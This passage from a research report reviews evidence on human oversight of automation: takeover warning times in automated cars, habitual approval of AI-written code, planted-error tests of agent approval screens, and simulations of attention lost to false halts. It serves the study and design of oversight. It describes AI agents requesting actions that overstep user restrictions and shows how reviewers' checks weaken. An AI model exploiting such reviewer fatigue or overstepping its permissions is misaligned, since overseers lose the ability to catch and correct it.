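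Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome improves as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then gets worse once the warning is needlessly long. They drew this inverted-U curve from the pattern of earlier findings and didn't fit it to data.

There is good evidence that results improve as warnings get longer, up to a point. The evidence that they then decline is thinner, and the decline is mainly in efficiency and comfort, while safety stays high. Some researchers have suggested that drivers could mistake long warnings for false alarms and ignore them, which would make long warnings dangerous. Preferences also differ, and older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. A designer who cares mostly about preventing crashes should probably choose a warning that is slightly too long over one that is slightly too short.

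### A warning that adapts to the driver

A fixed warning time is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for a better way to set it, using a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of the 57 participants took over from the automated car nine times while doing a memory task, with three levels of traffic and three levels of task difficulty. The warning always came 7 seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, which the driver had to change lanes to avoid.

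No drivers crashed. They were most satisfied, felt least at risk and steered most smoothly with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Heavier traffic made almost every measure worse, and most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds.

Because everyone had the same 7 seconds, a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. Those drivers may have been more skilled or faced an easier situation, so the experiment doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer warning.

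The researchers turned the drivers' stated preferences into a rule. The car predicts how long the driver will need to take over, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 5 would get 10.3. Oddly, the total drops just above the 3-second threshold, so a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get almost a second less than one with a predicted time of 3. These examples are derived from the rule.

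This rule matched the warning times drivers said they wanted with an average error 13 per cent smaller than that of the fixed 7 seconds. This is a weak comparison because drivers had already said that 7 seconds was too short, and a fixed warning of 8 or 9 seconds might have done just as well. No participant drove with the adaptive warning.

Driving with the system could change the result. If a slow driver gets a longer warning and responds even later, the car will predict a longer takeover time and extend the next warning too. With McDonald's slope, these increases would level off. A driver who takes 4 seconds to take over with a 7-second warning would first have the warning extended to 9.3 seconds. Eventually, the takeover time would settle at about 4.9 seconds and the warning at about 10.2 seconds (derived).

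### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of Zhang's 129 studies used real cars. Liang's review cites records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's collection. These drivers were probably trained staff who were already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

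*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) cautions that ordinary drivers may be slower than its volunteers, some of whom could roughly predict when the next takeover would come. Practice also makes people much faster. In Zhang's collection, people took control 1 second sooner the second time than the first. The Delft volunteers practised for ten minutes and then received each warning within a minute of switching on the automation, whereas an owner might go months without one.

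Road data don't yet fill this gap. In many cars on sale today, the driver has to supervise constantly and often takes over without being warned to. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore times drivers' actions from when the automation switched off, so it doesn't measure how long they take to respond to a warning.

### Habitual approval

People who review an AI agent's work at a hold point can take their time, but they may spend little of it checking.

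The best long-term evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people reviewing AI-written code in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. From the earlier to the later period of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share that requested changes halved from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. (Most other reviews only left comments.) The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

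The median time between a change arriving and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. People left fewer comments when they reviewed the changes, so the changes had probably spent longer in a queue. A simulation that treated those 13.5 hours as thinking time would greatly overestimate how carefully people checked.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The AI-written changes weren't getting smaller either. But the agents may have improved, and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

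Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The alternative was often to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers not to take repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the agent to decide alone next time, because the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

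Loss of skill could add to the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on agents get less practice at the work they are supposed to check and lose track of what the agent is doing. Their paper reviews other research and doesn't measure how much more slowly these people respond. If the median response time in the earlier halt example rose from 5 to 7 minutes, the chance of acting in time with a 5-minute halt would drop from 68 to 47 per cent (derived).

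### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can't tell from approval rates alone whether people approved the right things, but they can find out by planting requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the agent might ask to send a permitted person a file it had built from private data several steps earlier.

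Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, and the table gives the measured results.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

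Nobody made the volunteers wait, but they spent longer and made fewer mistakes when the screen gave them something useful to read. An enforced delay with only a short description on the screen would probably have helped much less. The last screen also took less time than the full log. Volunteers caught more unsafe requests with it, although that difference could be due to chance.

These volunteers knew they were in a test, and half of what they saw was unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably miss a larger share of the unsafe ones.

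Fewer interruptions don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 non-programmers to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of those seven. Another group first set standing rules, such as requiring the agent to ask before spending money, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet that group approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

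This fits poorly with the theory that people approve too much mainly because they see too many prompts. People who had set rules may have felt that the rules already protected them. However, the groups differed in several ways, and one simulated day is too short to show what fatigue does over months.

Experts miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the ratings off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that many of its 36 participants were highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's code. These participants ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defects, so more time for the same checks wouldn't have helped.

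### Pauses that end by themselves

People may hesitate to press a stop button when restarting is expensive. A simple rule shows how sure they need to be:

Chance of a fault that justifies intervening = cost of intervening ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose restarting a system takes two hours and a fault would do as much harm as 20 hours of downtime. An operator should press the stop button only if the chance of a fault is at least 10 per cent. If a 5-minute pause that ends by itself raises the chance of acting in time by 65 percentage points, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented or derived, and they ignore the downtime from any restart after the pause. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the prospect of a long restart deters real operators.

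Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, recommends temporary interventions that end after a set time or event. The automation then takes over again, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. For example, a driver who sees small children near a car that is parking itself could pause it until they have passed, and the car would then finish parking. Herrmann presents this as a design principle and doesn't report a test with users.

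As with a trading halt, the pause may end before anyone has dealt with the problem. A sensible design would therefore let the person extend the pause with one click, and would restart automatically only where continuing is reasonably safe.

### Other remedies

Most of the other proposals are also untested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction at important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with a second inspection when a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. A new reviewer needs longer to understand the work, and neither paper measures this delay.

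*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to interrupt people less often, such as asking them to approve a whole plan instead of each step. It finds that the methods companies use now involve a trade-off, because permission to skip future prompts also covers actions the user hasn't foreseen. Asking only about risky actions might avoid this, but the survey found no product that did so.

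The strongest evidence is for better screens, though the results are mixed. Hossain's volunteers made fewer mistakes when they had more relevant information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. A designer should therefore test a new screen with planted errors rather than rely on users' confidence.

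### Letting simulated people adapt

A simulation can include these changes with two additions to the earlier halt example, in which the available time without a halt is 100 seconds and the median response takes 300. One addition lets the required time grow with the time offered:

Mean required time = 359 seconds + 0.27 × seconds added by the halt

The 359 seconds is the mean from the earlier example. The slope comes from McDonald's review and describes drivers who had up to 30 seconds of warning, so applying it to halts of several minutes is a guess.

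The other addition lowers the chance that the person looks at all. Here each false halt reduces that chance by 2 per cent of its current value, until it reaches a minimum of 20 per cent:

Chance of acting in time = chance of looking × chance of finishing in time

The 2 per cent is invented, but it is the same order of magnitude as the decline in the code reviews. Yu's reviewers averaged 29 reviews each, and a 22 per cent decline over 29 reviews is a little under 1 per cent per review (derived). The comparison is loose because comments are only a rough sign of attention and most of those reviews weren't false alarms.

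| Assumption about the person | 5-minute halt | 15-minute halt |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 68% | 98% |
| Takes longer when given longer | 56% | 87% |
| The same, after 10 false halts | 45% | 71% |
| The same, after 30 false halts | 30% | 48% |
| The same, after 80 or more false halts | 11% | 17% |

After 30 false halts, people who adapt are less likely to act in time during a 15-minute halt than people who never adapt are during a 5-minute halt. Most of that loss comes from people not looking, so reducing false halts would help more than lengthening each halt.

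Adaptation can also change which trigger is best. The next table uses the earlier imaginary stock, whose trigger was a fall of 2, 3 or 4 per cent. It shows the chance that a 5-minute halt starts in an emergency and somebody then acts in time. All the figures are derived.

| Fall that triggers a halt | At the start | After 60 trading days, losing 2% per false halt | After 60 trading days, losing 0.2% per false halt |
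|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 11% | 44% |
| 3% | 47% | 41% | 46% |
| 4% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The 2 per cent trigger is best at first because it misses the fewest emergencies. But it causes nearly two false halts a day, which reduce people's attention, and within five trading days the 3 per cent trigger works better. If attention declines ten times more slowly, this takes about nine weeks. In a simulation where human attention stays constant, the 2 per cent trigger would always be best.

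This model is deliberately simple and leaves out both recovery and practice. A holiday or a real emergency would probably restore some attention, and practice made drivers faster at their second takeover. Frequent halts could therefore make people less likely to respond, but faster when they do, and a good simulation would track both effects.

### Which of these studies exist

Most simulations that include a person keep that person's behaviour fixed. The simulated grid operators described earlier respond as well to the thousandth failure as to the first.

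A few simulations let people's behaviour change over time. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer who tires loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each item beyond their capacity, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes that each prompt makes people more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of its approval policies changed with the assumed strength of this effect, much as the best trigger does in the table above.

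| How the study treats people | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | Simulated grid operators | Any adaptation |
| Drift by an assumed rule | Turan; *Approve What, Exactly?* | A rate measured in people |
| Real participants in one session | The Delft experiment; Hossain and colleagues; Yan | Change over weeks or months |
| Records of real work over months | Yu and colleagues | Planted errors and a comparison group |
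| Real participants over many sessions, with and without a slowdown | Apparently none | The study itself |

The missing study would be expensive but feasible. Suppose frequent false halts cut the share of people who look from 90 per cent to 70 per cent. Researchers would need about 60 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop. If each person attended 30 sessions before a single planted emergency, the study would take about 3,600 sessions (both the group size and the session total are calculated for this report). A company could do it more cheaply by planting an occasional harmless fault in its reviewers' normal work and recording who notices and how long they take.
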